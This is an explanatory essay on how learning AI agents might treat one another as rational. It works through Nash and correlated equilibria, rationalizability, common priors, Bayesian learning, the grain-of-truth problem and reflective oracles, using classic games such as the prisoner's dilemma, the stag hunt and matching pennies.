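# Equilibrium reasoning among learning AI agents: what it takes for artificial agents to treat one another as equally rational

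## What it means for AI agents to treat each other as rational

Equilibrium reasoning is a way of predicting agents who are also making predictions. An agent, or player, is any system that chooses actions to advance a goal in a setting where others also choose, such as a trading program, a self-driving car, or a language model that negotiates a price for its user. Suppose agents A and B each try to predict the other in order to choose well. A's forecast of B then has to include B's forecast of A, which includes A's forecast of B, and so on with no natural stopping point.

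The standard illustration is a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover, with Professor Moriarty in pursuit, and can get off early at Canterbury. He could escape to the Continent from Dover, but Moriarty knows that, and Holmes knows that he knows. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* recounts how the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analyzed the case in their 1944 book on game theory, the mathematical study of such situations. They gave each outcome a number and found that Holmes should get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60 percent, while Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60 percent. Holmes then has a 52 percent chance of surviving. Neither man can do better by changing only his own odds, so neither gains from further guessing about what the other thinks.

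Game theorists call such a resting point an equilibrium. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. They argue that if designers build AIs to be rational, those AIs should treat each other as rational, "at least as a baseline assumption", and so should expect their joint decisions to be in equilibrium.

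Parkes and Wellman themselves raise two doubts about this. A game may have several equilibria, and an agent cannot infer which one its partners have in mind just by assuming they are rational. The existence of an equilibrium also does not show that agents who start somewhere else would ever reach it. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview about the article, Parkes added a third doubt. He expected perfect rationality to stay out of reach in many complex settings because some problems are too hard for anyone to solve optimally, even though researchers had by then effectively solved a two-player form of poker after decades of work.

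The proposal still has considerable merit. AIs may come closer to the economists' ideal than people do, and people design both the agents and the rules under which they meet, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also emphasizes. But the ideal comes from models that economists keep simple so that they can prove things about fully rational agents, as *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out. Learning never makes an agent in these models better at reasoning, since it already decides optimally. The agents also do not talk, whereas AI agents built on language models do, and language shapes how they reason.

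### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants the resulting outcome. In the simplest case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls a game in strategic form, each player chooses once, without seeing what the others choose.

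*Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of two drivers who arrive at a crossing at the same time. Each can stop or go. A driver who stops earns 0, a driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, and if both go, each loses 100. A driver's strategy can be a single action or a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the driver believes the other will do. In this example, the best response is to stop if the other driver is expected to go, and to go if the other is expected to stop.

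A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. The crossing has three. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops. The third is mixed. If the other driver stops with probability p, going earns p − 100(1 − p) on average, and stopping earns 0. The two are equal when p is 100/101, so if both drivers stop with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is still poor for both drivers. They earn 0 on average, they usually both stop, and they crash about once in ten thousand meetings.

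A traffic light does much better by showing one driver green and the other red, with each driver getting green half the time. A driver who sees red can infer that the other sees green, so stopping is the best response, and going on green is best for the same reason. Each driver now gets an average payoff of one half, and nobody crashes. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates play and each agent does best to follow its own part of the signal. No pair of independent mixed strategies can reproduce it, because drivers who randomize independently will sometimes both go. *Setting and equilibria* (Farina, 2024) presents correlated equilibrium as a relaxation of Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which an agent's signal gives it no information about the other agents' signals.

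Exact equilibrium is hard for any real system to reach. An approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, requires only that no agent can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing its strategy alone.

### Four games

Three two-player games and one game with many players show what the assumption of rationality can settle and what it leaves open. The table gives the payoffs of the two-player games, with the first player's payoff first.

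| Game (first action / second action) | Both take the first action | Only the first player takes it | Only the second player takes it | Both take the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 6 instead of 4 against a partner who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner who defects. An agent can see that defecting is better in both cases without assuming anything about its partner's rationality. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it earns each agent 1, when each would have earned 4 if both had cooperated.

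The picture changes in a repeated game, in which the same agents play the same game again and again and can react to what happened before. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, compares two strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma: always defect, or cooperate until the other side defects and then never again (a "trigger" strategy). With the payoffs in the table and a 60 percent chance of another round each time, two trigger players expect 10 each over the whole game. A constant defector who meets a trigger player expects only 7.5, so defection no longer pays against a partner of that kind. Two constant defectors expect 2.5 each, though, and a trigger player who meets one expects 1.5, so defecting is still right against a defector. Both patterns are equilibria. Repetition has turned a game with one answer into a game with at least two. (If both agents know which round is the last, the argument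 for cooperating collapses from the end: they defect in the last round, so there is nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start.)

Matching pennies is the Holmes problem with simpler numbers. Two players each show a coin. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable will lose to an opponent who predicts it, and in the only equilibrium each player shows heads half the time. So a rational agent facing another can predict only the odds of each choice. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, every strategy earns 0 on average, so an agent has no positive reason to mix evenly itself. Game theorists disagree about whether a mixed strategy describes real randomising or just the opponent's uncertainty. The game also shows that approximate equilibrium allows small deviations. If the first player shows heads 51 percent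 of the time while the second still mixes evenly, the second could gain an average of 0.02 a round by always showing tails, so the pair is in an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon equal to 0.02.

The stag hunt, which Skyrms takes from a passage in Rousseau, poses a more practical difficulty. Two hunters can bring down a stag together but not alone, and either can catch a hare without help. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. With these payoffs, the stag is worth the risk only if the partner will hunt it with a probability above three-quarters, and a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either should take the hare. Knowing that the partner is rational does not settle the choice, because a rational partner faces the same uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes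 the regress in games of this type, where one player needs to expect the other to go along, which requires the other to expect the same of the first, and so on through third-order, fourth-order and fifth-order expectations. Economists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of which equilibrium agents will play.

In the last game, a group of players each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A rational player's guess depends on its beliefs about the others' rationality. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. An agent who is sure that the others see this can rule out everything above 44. If it is also sure that the others are sure, the ceiling falls to 30. Twelve such layers of reasoning bring the ceiling below 1, but bringing it to 0, the only equilibrium, takes infinitely many. Those infinite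 layers require common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is stronger than everyone knowing the same fact. If each student in a class has privately heard that the teacher will be late, each may think that nobody else has. Once one of them tells the whole class aloud, the fact is common knowledge.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tested the game on groups of 15 to 18 people. Her model of their thinking has become the usual example of level-k reasoning, in which an agent reasons for a fixed number of steps, k, and best responds to agents that reason one step less. A level-0 player guesses 50, the average of random guesses. A level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 33. Level-2 players guess 22, level-3 players guess 15, and the guesses approach 0 as k grows. Each player assumes that everyone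 else reasons exactly one step less, so level-k players do not regard each other as equals.

Most of Nagel's subjects reasoned shallowly. The average first guess in the two-thirds version was about 37, which put the target between 24 and 25. Nobody guessed 0. In this version and the one-half version, almost half of the first guesses were close to level 1 or level 2. Guesses fell over four rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning, now counted from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. A perfect game theorist who guessed 0 in the first round would have lost, because the deduction, though valid, rested on the false premise that the other players would reason the same way.

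### Three meanings of "equally rational"

"Equally rational" can mean that the agents are equally good at optimising, so each makes the best decision available given its information. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* defines full rationality along these lines. Two agents can meet this standard and still do badly together. In a stag hunt, suppose one hunter expects the other to go for the stag and does so too, while the other has doubts and goes for the hare. Each has responded optimally to its beliefs, but the first goes home with nothing. The failure comes from the hunters' beliefs, and skill at optimising only affects how well they act on those beliefs.

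It can also mean that the agents believe each other to be good optimisers. Epistemic game theory, which studies what players know and believe about one another, treats this as a separate assumption and allows for players who think their opponents may choose irrationally. The *Epistemic Foundations* entry quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who sees other people's acts, like natural disasters, as simply facts about an uncertain world. On that view, an opponent's rationality is one more piece of evidence about what it will do. Parkes and Wellman's baseline is an assumption of this sort, and it can be wrong even when the agent making it reasons perfectly.

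Equal rationality can also mean that the agents reason in the same way. *Modern and Postmodern Challenges to Game Theory* (2017) observes that theorists can picture players as identical computers that run the same software on the same information and so always reach the same conclusion. It objects that human reasoning is neither unique nor transparent enough to fit this picture. The picture can be literally true of AI agents, since two of them may be copies of one program. If two copies with the same inputs always choose alike in the prisoner's dilemma, they can only both cooperate, for 4 each, or both defect, for 1 each. Whether this gives a copy a reason to cooperate is disputed, because a best response takes the partner's move as given, and defecting is better against either move. Agents that reason identically can also play badly. If two copies of a program that always guesses 33 play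 the guessing game against each other, either could win outright by guessing lower.

Theorists have proposed six ways for agents to justify the assumption of equal rationality or to do without it. The most direct is to take everyone's rationality as given and deduce the equilibrium from the payoffs. In the second, Bayesian agents start with a range of beliefs about each other and revise them as they play, with the aim of making their predictions accurate. The third ignores the partner's reasoning. Each agent follows a simple learning rule that keeps its regret low, meaning that it earns nearly as much as the best single fixed action would have earned, and the overall pattern of play moves toward a form of equilibrium. In the fourth, agents that are copies or near-copies might treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. In the fifth, agents settle the rules of interaction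 before they play, for instance by adding a mediator that can move for both players in a prisoner's dilemma. In the sixth, each agent builds a model of the partners it actually has, however deep or shallow their reasoning, rather than starting from the assumption that they are equally rational.

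## The case for assuming rationality and deducing the equilibrium

When two agents meet for the first time, they may know little about each other except what each wants and that both are good at getting it. According to the most direct argument for equilibrium, this can be enough. If each agent knows the payoffs and assumes the other is rational, it can work out what the other will do before anyone moves, even if they have never played together and cannot talk. That would be very useful to AI agents from different developers, which will often meet as strangers.

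### What rationality alone rules out

Bernheim (*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, 1984) and Pearce (*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, 1984) independently worked out how much can be deduced from assuming that agents are rational. Bernheim assumed that every agent plays a best response to its beliefs about the others, and that this is common knowledge.

These assumptions let us rule out strategies in rounds. For each agent, we first delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the others. A rational agent will not use these strategies, so an agent that is sure of the others' rationality should give them no probability. Some of the remaining strategies may have made sense only as replies to the deleted ones, so we delete those too, and repeat until no more can be deleted. Bernheim and Pearce call the strategies that remain "rationalizable".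 With two players, the procedure amounts to repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative earns more whatever the other player does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example in which Ann chooses a row and Bob a column, with Ann's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
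| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob always earns more from left than from right, so he will not play right. Bottom is a good choice for Ann only if Bob might play right, so she can drop it once she is sure that he is rational. No more choices can be eliminated after that, and each player has two left. Rational players who commonly believe in each other's rationality will end up in one of the four remaining cells, and any of the four is possible.

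In the prisoner's dilemma, the procedure strikes out cooperating in the first round and leaves only the equilibrium. (This assumes that neither agent thinks its own choice is tied to its partner's.)

In the guessing game, each round of deletion lowers the ceiling on sensible guesses, first to 67, but the deleted guesses are only weakly dominated. A guess of 67 never does worse than a guess of 80 and sometimes does better, but an agent that expects everyone else to guess 90 has no reason to prefer it, because either would win. A guess of 90 makes sense in the same way to an agent that expects everyone else to guess 95, and if the rules permit fractions, this chain of beliefs can go on forever without reaching 100. So 80 is rationalizable. Bernheim gives a simpler game with the same problem, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower one wins. The only sensible choice is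 1, but every positive integer is rationalizable.

His remedy is to assume that agents are never completely certain that others will avoid a particular choice. An agent that assigns a little probability to every possible guess has a reason to prefer 67 to 80. The remedy is a bit awkward, though, because the next round of deletion depends on agents being confident that nobody will guess above 67.

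In matching pennies, the procedure removes nothing. The first player can show heads because it expects the second to show heads. The second might do so if it expects tails from the first, which it might if it thinks the first expects tails. These beliefs continue in a circle, and all of them are consistent with both players being rational. The procedure also removes nothing in the stag hunt, so even common belief in rationality does not rule out a mismatch between the hunters.

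The same gap can arise in a game with a single Nash equilibrium. In one of Bernheim's examples, the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, but two evenly matched players who ignore it and try to outguess each other can expect 3.5 each. For a large class of games with continuous choices, he showed that, with rare exceptions, deduction singles out the Nash equilibrium only if it is unique and stable. An equilibrium is stable in this sense if agents who keep best-responding to each other's latest choice would reach it from any starting point.

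### What agents must know to reach Nash equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what else agents need to know. If every agent is rational and knows what the others will do, each is best-responding, which is a Nash equilibrium by definition. Usually, though, an agent has only a set of probabilities for the others' actions, called a conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two agents' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both agents know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. Common knowledge is not required, because neither agent has to know that the other knows these things.

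The proof uses two agents, Rowena and Colin. Colin knows that Rowena is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about his action. Any action he thinks she might choose must therefore be a best response to that conjecture. The same is true of any action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose, so each conjecture includes only best responses to the other.

The stag hunt shows which beliefs this rules out. Suppose Rowena thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Colin will hunt the stag. Her best response is to hunt it too. Colin knows this, so he must be certain that she will, which makes stag his best response. But Rowena knows his conjecture as well, so she must be certain that he will hunt the stag, which contradicts her 90 percent estimate. Only three pairs of conjectures are possible: each hunter is certain the other will hunt the stag, each is certain the other will hunt hare,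 or each puts the chance that the other will hunt the stag at exactly three-quarters. The hunters' beliefs must be in equilibrium, but the theorem does not determine which one.

With three or more agents, the conditions are much more demanding. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the agents must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information does. Aumann and Brandenburger show why with an example in which Rowena and Colin play matching pennies and a third player, Matt, can bet on the result. Matt can take a sure payoff of 2, or a gamble that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, the gamble is worth 1.5, and Matt takes the sure 2. But he might think the coins will match three times in four, even though he agrees that each is equally likely to show heads or tails. The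 gamble is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. This can happen even if the players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and they know one another's conjectures.

The requirement to know conjectures looks like the hardest to meet, even for two agents. A developer can try to make an agent rational and can publish its goals, but a partner still wouldn't know what the agent expects. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know a salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of this story. Bernheim allows that agents may share expectations because one choice stands out, but only if it stands out to all of them. In an example he borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two natives would go to Grand Central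 Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, but a native who has to meet a tourist has no obvious place to go. AI agents from different developers could easily be in that position.

### Rationality with a common prior

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, had earlier given an argument that does not require agents to know each other's conjectures. He conceded that the usual argument for Nash equilibrium, in which each agent plays its part because it expects the other to, will strike many people as circular. He instead assumed only a common prior and common knowledge that every agent maximises its expected payoff given its information, and showed that the agents' choices then form a correlated equilibrium.

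At the crossing in the traffic-light example, each driver has some private information and chooses the best action given that information. Because stopping is the best choice in each situation where a driver stops, the driver could not gain on average by going in all of those situations instead. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium, with the drivers' own information in place of the light. The common prior ensures that both drivers calculate their averages from the same probabilities.

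The information can be private. In one of Aumann's examples, the game of chicken, each player can yield or push ahead. If both yield, both get 6. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0. Suppose the players' information leads to three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first yields, or only the second does. A player whose information leads them to push ahead can infer that the other will yield, and 7 is better than 6. A player whose information leads them to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or push ahead, so yielding earns 4 on average and pushing ahead earns 3.5. Each player therefore does best by acting on their information, and they average 5 each, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

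This claim describes the overall pattern of play, which the agents' beliefs in any one encounter may not match. It also leaves equilibrium selection open, because every Nash equilibrium of the game, and every mixture of those equilibria, still qualifies.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are the best case

The argument is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins what the other loses. Von Neumann proved that every such game with finitely many actions has a value, v. The first player has a strategy that guarantees winning at least v on average, and the second has one that guarantees losing no more than that. In matching pennies v is 0, and either player can guarantee it by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. So players do have a good reason to mix evenly, because no opponent can exploit that strategy, however well the opponent predicts.

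An agent that plays such a strategy needs no beliefs about its opponent. Equilibrium selection is not a problem either. If a game has two equilibria and each player follows a different one, the first player's strategy still earns at least v and the second's still gives up at most v, so the result is exactly v and neither can gain by switching. A shared signal would not change the average result because, as Aumann notes, every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a mixture of pairs of these safe strategies.

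This guarantee makes equilibrium a sensible target for programs that play two-player poker. But safe play can fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. If the second player in matching pennies shows heads 80 percent of the time, the first could earn 0.6 a round on average by always showing heads, but an even mix still earns 0. Also, in many tasks people might give AI agents, such as negotiating or driving, both sides can gain or lose together.

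### Equilibrium as a forecast

Assuming equilibrium may also be a good way to predict agents that do not reason about equilibrium themselves. *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of this from a 2002 tournament. In each game, eight trading programs each bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for eight clients. Flight prices tended to rise, which favored buying early. But the hotel auctions closed one at a time from the fourth minute on, so an agent that bought flights at the start had to forecast hotel prices.

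Of the 13 agents whose designers reported explicit forecasts, ten relied on past prices and two on machine learning. Only Walverine, built by Wellman and colleagues, used equilibrium analysis. It searched for a competitive equilibrium, meaning prices at which demand for each hotel on each night would equal the 16 rooms on sale if every agent took prices as given. Walverine had its own clients' preferences and estimated the demand of the other 56 clients from the distribution in the tournament's rules. Starting from a guess, it raised the price wherever demand exceeded 16 rooms and lowered it wherever rooms were left over, repeating this 300 times.

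Over the 60 games of the semifinals and finals, Walverine's forecasts did not differ in accuracy to a statistically significant degree from those of ATTac, the agent with the best machine-learning predictor. They were significantly better than every other agent's, even though Walverine used no data from past games and none of its rivals computed an equilibrium.

Walverine's forecasts were good partly because they used flight prices. Cheap flights on a given day attract travellers and push up the price of rooms, and only the three best forecasters took this into account. When Wellman and colleagues had Walverine ignore flight prices, the average value lost per client to imperfect forecasts rose from 38.0 to 47.9. Good forecasts also weren't enough to win. Walverine came fifth of the eight finalists, and the winner had simply averaged past prices. A market with 64 clients is also probably an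 easy case for this kind of model, because individual quirks tend to cancel out, whereas they would not in a stag hunt between two agents.

### Irrational moves and differing priors

Deduction leads to a puzzle when agents take turns. In a short version of the centipede game, Ann can stop at once, which pays her 1 and Bob 0, or pass. Bob can then stop, which pays Ann 0 and himself 3, or pass back. If he passes, Ann makes the last move. She can stop, which pays her 4 and Bob 2, or pass, which pays her 3 and Bob 5. Reasoning backward from the end, Ann would stop at her last move, because 4 is more than 3. Bob can foresee that, so he would stop and take 3 instead of waiting for 2. Ann should therefore stop at once, though both would have done better if each had passed once.

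But Bob gets to move only if Ann has passed, which a rational Ann was not supposed to do. If she passes, he might conclude that she is irrational and may pass again at the end. If he thinks the chance that she will pass again is above one-third, passing is his best response. A rational Ann who foresees this has a good reason to pass, so the argument that she would stop at once fails.

One reply is that Bob should treat Ann's move as a slip and still expect her to be rational, so the backward reasoning still works. Another is that he should look for an explanation that makes sense of her move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the long dispute over such games to different views of how players should revise their beliefs after an unexpected move. Assuming rationality doesn't settle which view is right. For AI agents, a slip is a realistic explanation. The 2002 version of ATTac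 forecast much worse than the 2001 version, and Wellman and colleagues suspected that a last-minute change of computing environment had introduced a bug. An opponent that sees only an agent's moves may find it hard to tell a bug from a strategy. The puzzle does not arise when all agents move once and at the same time.

The common prior is a more general worry. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial, and it isn't obvious where agents would get a common prior. Aumann replies that probabilities, unlike tastes, should be based on information. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one ought to like. If two people have always had exactly the same information, he sees no rational basis for them to disagree. Aumann counts experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup as information, which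 makes the assumption easier to accept but harder to apply, since no two people have all of that in common. Two copies of one AI model come much closer, but agents that different companies train on different data may not, however rational they are.

The assumption of a common prior matters a great deal. Aumann describes a zero-sum game in which the first player can secure a payoff of 1. If the players have different priors, both may pass up their safe strategies because each expects to win 9 with probability two-thirds and lose 9 otherwise, for an expected gain of 3 at the other's expense. They can't both be right, but each is choosing rationally given its own prior. Without a common prior, common knowledge of rationality guarantees little more than rationalizable play, so agents that start with different beliefs would have to reconcile them some other way, such as by learning from experience.

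## The case for Bayesian agents that learn to predict each other

Agents that cannot deduce what a partner will do may still learn to predict it by watching the partner play. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies its partner might be using. After every round, it shifts probability toward the strategies that better predicted the partner's move. It then acts to maximize its expected payoff given its updated beliefs. The agent doesn't need to share a prior with its partner, know the partner's payoffs, or assume that the partner is rational.

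In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied Bayesian players who repeat the same game forever, each knowing its own payoffs and seeing every past move. They proved that if the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use, their forecasts become accurate in the long run and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The simplest way to meet this condition is for beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", which means each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

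Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, explains that an agent can learn to predict a partner that is also learning because the partner's strategy stays fixed. A strategy in a repeated game is a complete rule for what to do after every possible history. A partner that revises its beliefs and changes its actions is still following one such rule, because its prior and its way of updating and choosing were in place from the start.

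### Why forecasts become accurate

The proof has two steps. The first shows that an agent with a grain of truth can't keep being surprised by its partner. Suppose an agent gives its partner's true strategy a prior probability of one in a thousand. The agent then gives every possible sequence of the partner's moves, in advance, at least a thousandth of its true probability, because the true strategy alone contributes that much.

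Suppose the partner's strategy involves no randomness. Each time the partner makes a move to which the agent gave a chance of 50 percent or less, the probability the agent has assigned to the whole sequence of moves falls by at least half. Ten such surprises would bring it down to 1/1024 or lower, which is below the floor, so there can be at most nine. If the grain of truth were much smaller, with a prior probability of one in a million, the limit would rise only to 19. If the partner does randomise, a similar argument limits the total amount by which the agent's forecasts can differ from the true odds. Kang takes the general version, which covers forecasts of the whole future of the game, from a 1962 theorem by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

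The second step is that an agent responding optimally to a nearly correct forecast is also responding nearly optimally to what will really happen. Once every agent does this, none can gain much by switching strategies, so they are in an approximate equilibrium.

The second step has a catch, because agents learn only about the path the game takes. An agent may stay wrong forever about how its partner would react to a move it never tries. For example, it may never undercut a rival's price because it fears a price war that the rival would not start. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion therefore concerns observable behaviour, which comes to resemble play in some approximate Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium the rival might start the price war, even though the actual rival would not.

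### A prisoner's dilemma where beliefs contain the truth

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A payoff in the next round counts d times as much as the same payoff now, where d is the discount factor. A chance d of another round has the same effect. Suppose the partner uses grim trigger, the unforgiving trigger strategy described in that section.

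Cooperating forever is worth 4/(1 − d) against this partner. Defecting at once earns 6 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 6 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both by 1 − d gives 4 and 6 − 5d, so cooperating is worth more if d is above 0.4.

A real partner may instead plan to defect from, say, round 10 on, whatever happens before that. Kalai and Lehrer's example uses a family of such strategies. Each one punishes a defection by defecting forever. Even without a defection to punish, it may start defecting in the first round, in some later round fixed in advance, or never.

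Let d be 0.6, and suppose that both agents have cooperated for eight rounds. In round 9, one agent thinks its partner will either defect from round 10 on, with probability p, or never defect first. As in the first section, defecting now is worth 7.5 in total, and continued cooperation is worth 10 if the partner never defects first. If the partner will defect from round 10 on, cooperating until it does is worth only 4.9. The agent should therefore cooperate as long as p is below about 49 percent. If the partner then cooperates in round 10, the agent can rule out the first possibility and cooperate for good.

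The best response to any mixture of these strategies is either to cooperate up to some round and defect afterwards, or never to defect first. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the family defects forever, so returning to cooperation gains nothing. The best response is therefore also in the family. Two agents that give every strategy in the family some probability both have a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains that they end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

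The priors determine which of these happens. An agent that puts p at 60 percent will defect in round 9 even if its partner would have cooperated forever. From round 10 on, its forecasts are perfectly accurate, but each agent earns 1 a round instead of 4. Agents that predict each other accurately reach an equilibrium, but it can easily be the worse one.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

The grim-trigger result depends on which strategies the family contains. Leike and colleagues point out that it fails if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. An agent that has defected may now want to try cooperating again, in case its partner is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate in return. No strategy in the enlarged family makes this test, so the best response falls outside the family, and the agents no longer have a grain of truth about each other.

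An agent that learns about a set of strategies and responds optimally usually has to be more sophisticated than anything in the set. This isn't a problem when the agent is predicting the weather, but when two such agents try to predict each other, each would have to be more sophisticated than the other, which is impossible.

Making the set of strategies either tiny or huge avoids the problem but doesn't help much. If the set holds only one equilibrium strategy for each player, everyone's beliefs are correct from the start and there is nothing to learn. If it holds every possible strategy, it contains the best responses, but there are too many strategies for a prior to give each one a positive probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the "grain of truth problem" as finding a reasonably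 large set between these extremes that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

Matching pennies shows how natural beliefs can fail. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a biased coin every round and tries to learn the bias. The player who wants to match might eventually put the chance of heads at 53 percent. Heads is then the better choice, so that player shows heads for certain. The other player reasons the same way and makes a definite choice too. Since neither is tossing a coin, both follow patterns that the other's prior ruled out.

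The economist John Nachbar proved in papers from 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty goes well beyond coin-tossing beliefs. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise his results, they apply to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who must fix a single action can guarantee less than it could get by knowing the other side's strategy. In such games, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

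- The agents learn to predict each other.
- The set includes simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- Every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, which only ever takes actions that the original takes with at least some minimum probability.
- Each agent has a nearly best response in the set.

The conflict is easiest to see with deterministic strategies. Suppose the player who wants to match follows a fixed rule. The set then also contains the reverse of that rule, which shows tails whenever the rule shows heads. An opponent who uses the reverse wins every round. But the first player considers the reverse possible and so learns to predict it. A player who can predict the opponent in matching pennies should win, so the rule cannot have been a best response.

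Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that cleverer beliefs would not help in some games. Their argument places no restrictions on the players' priors or how they learn. They imagine two people, A and B, who play matching pennies once a day for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes these treats.

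Suppose A's forecast leads A to show heads for certain. If B predicts well, B will expect heads and show tails for certain. If A also predicts well, A will expect tails and switch. No pair of definite choices is stable, so if both players predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. But a strictly rational player randomises only if both choices are worth exactly the same to it.

Foster and Young give the example of a B who thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if its payoffs from the four outcomes balance at exactly that probability. If B's payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range before the first day, the probability of this is zero. Only a finite number of histories are possible by any given day, so B has only a finite number of possible forecasts, and the probability stays at zero however long they play. At least one player is therefore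 predicting badly, and play never settles near equilibrium. In the published version, Foster and Young conclude that predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. The economist James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead.

The argument depends on strict rationality, which requires a player to choose the better action every time, however small the difference in value. It does not apply to an agent willing to randomise between two almost equally good actions. Foster and Young also make clear that it is the players themselves who fail to predict each other. To an outsider, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails may look just like an equilibrium, and some simple learning rules aim for such frequencies directly, without trying to form correct beliefs.

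### Reflective oracles

Computer programs face a similar problem. If agent A has agent B's code, A could run it to see what B will do. But if B does the same with A's code, then A simulates B simulating A, and so on, and neither program finishes.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that would let the programs skip the simulation. A question to the oracle consists of a program, an input for it (such as the history of the game so far), and a probability p. The oracle must answer yes if the program would output 1 on that input with a probability higher than p, and no if the probability is lower. The program in the question may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers have to be correct even when the program's behaviour depends on them.

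The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed. This is the equilibrium of matching pennies again, with the program as the player who wins on a mismatch.

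An agent can use the oracle to estimate its partner's probabilities by asking whether the chance of a given move is above one-half, then above one-quarter or three-quarters, and so on until the estimate is precise enough. To choose between two actions, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability one-half plus half the difference in expected payoff (the first action's minus the second's), with payoffs measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one-half. If the answer is yes, the first action is at least as good as the second, and if no, the second is at least as good as the first. If the actions are tied, the oracle may answer at random, making the agent's choice random too.

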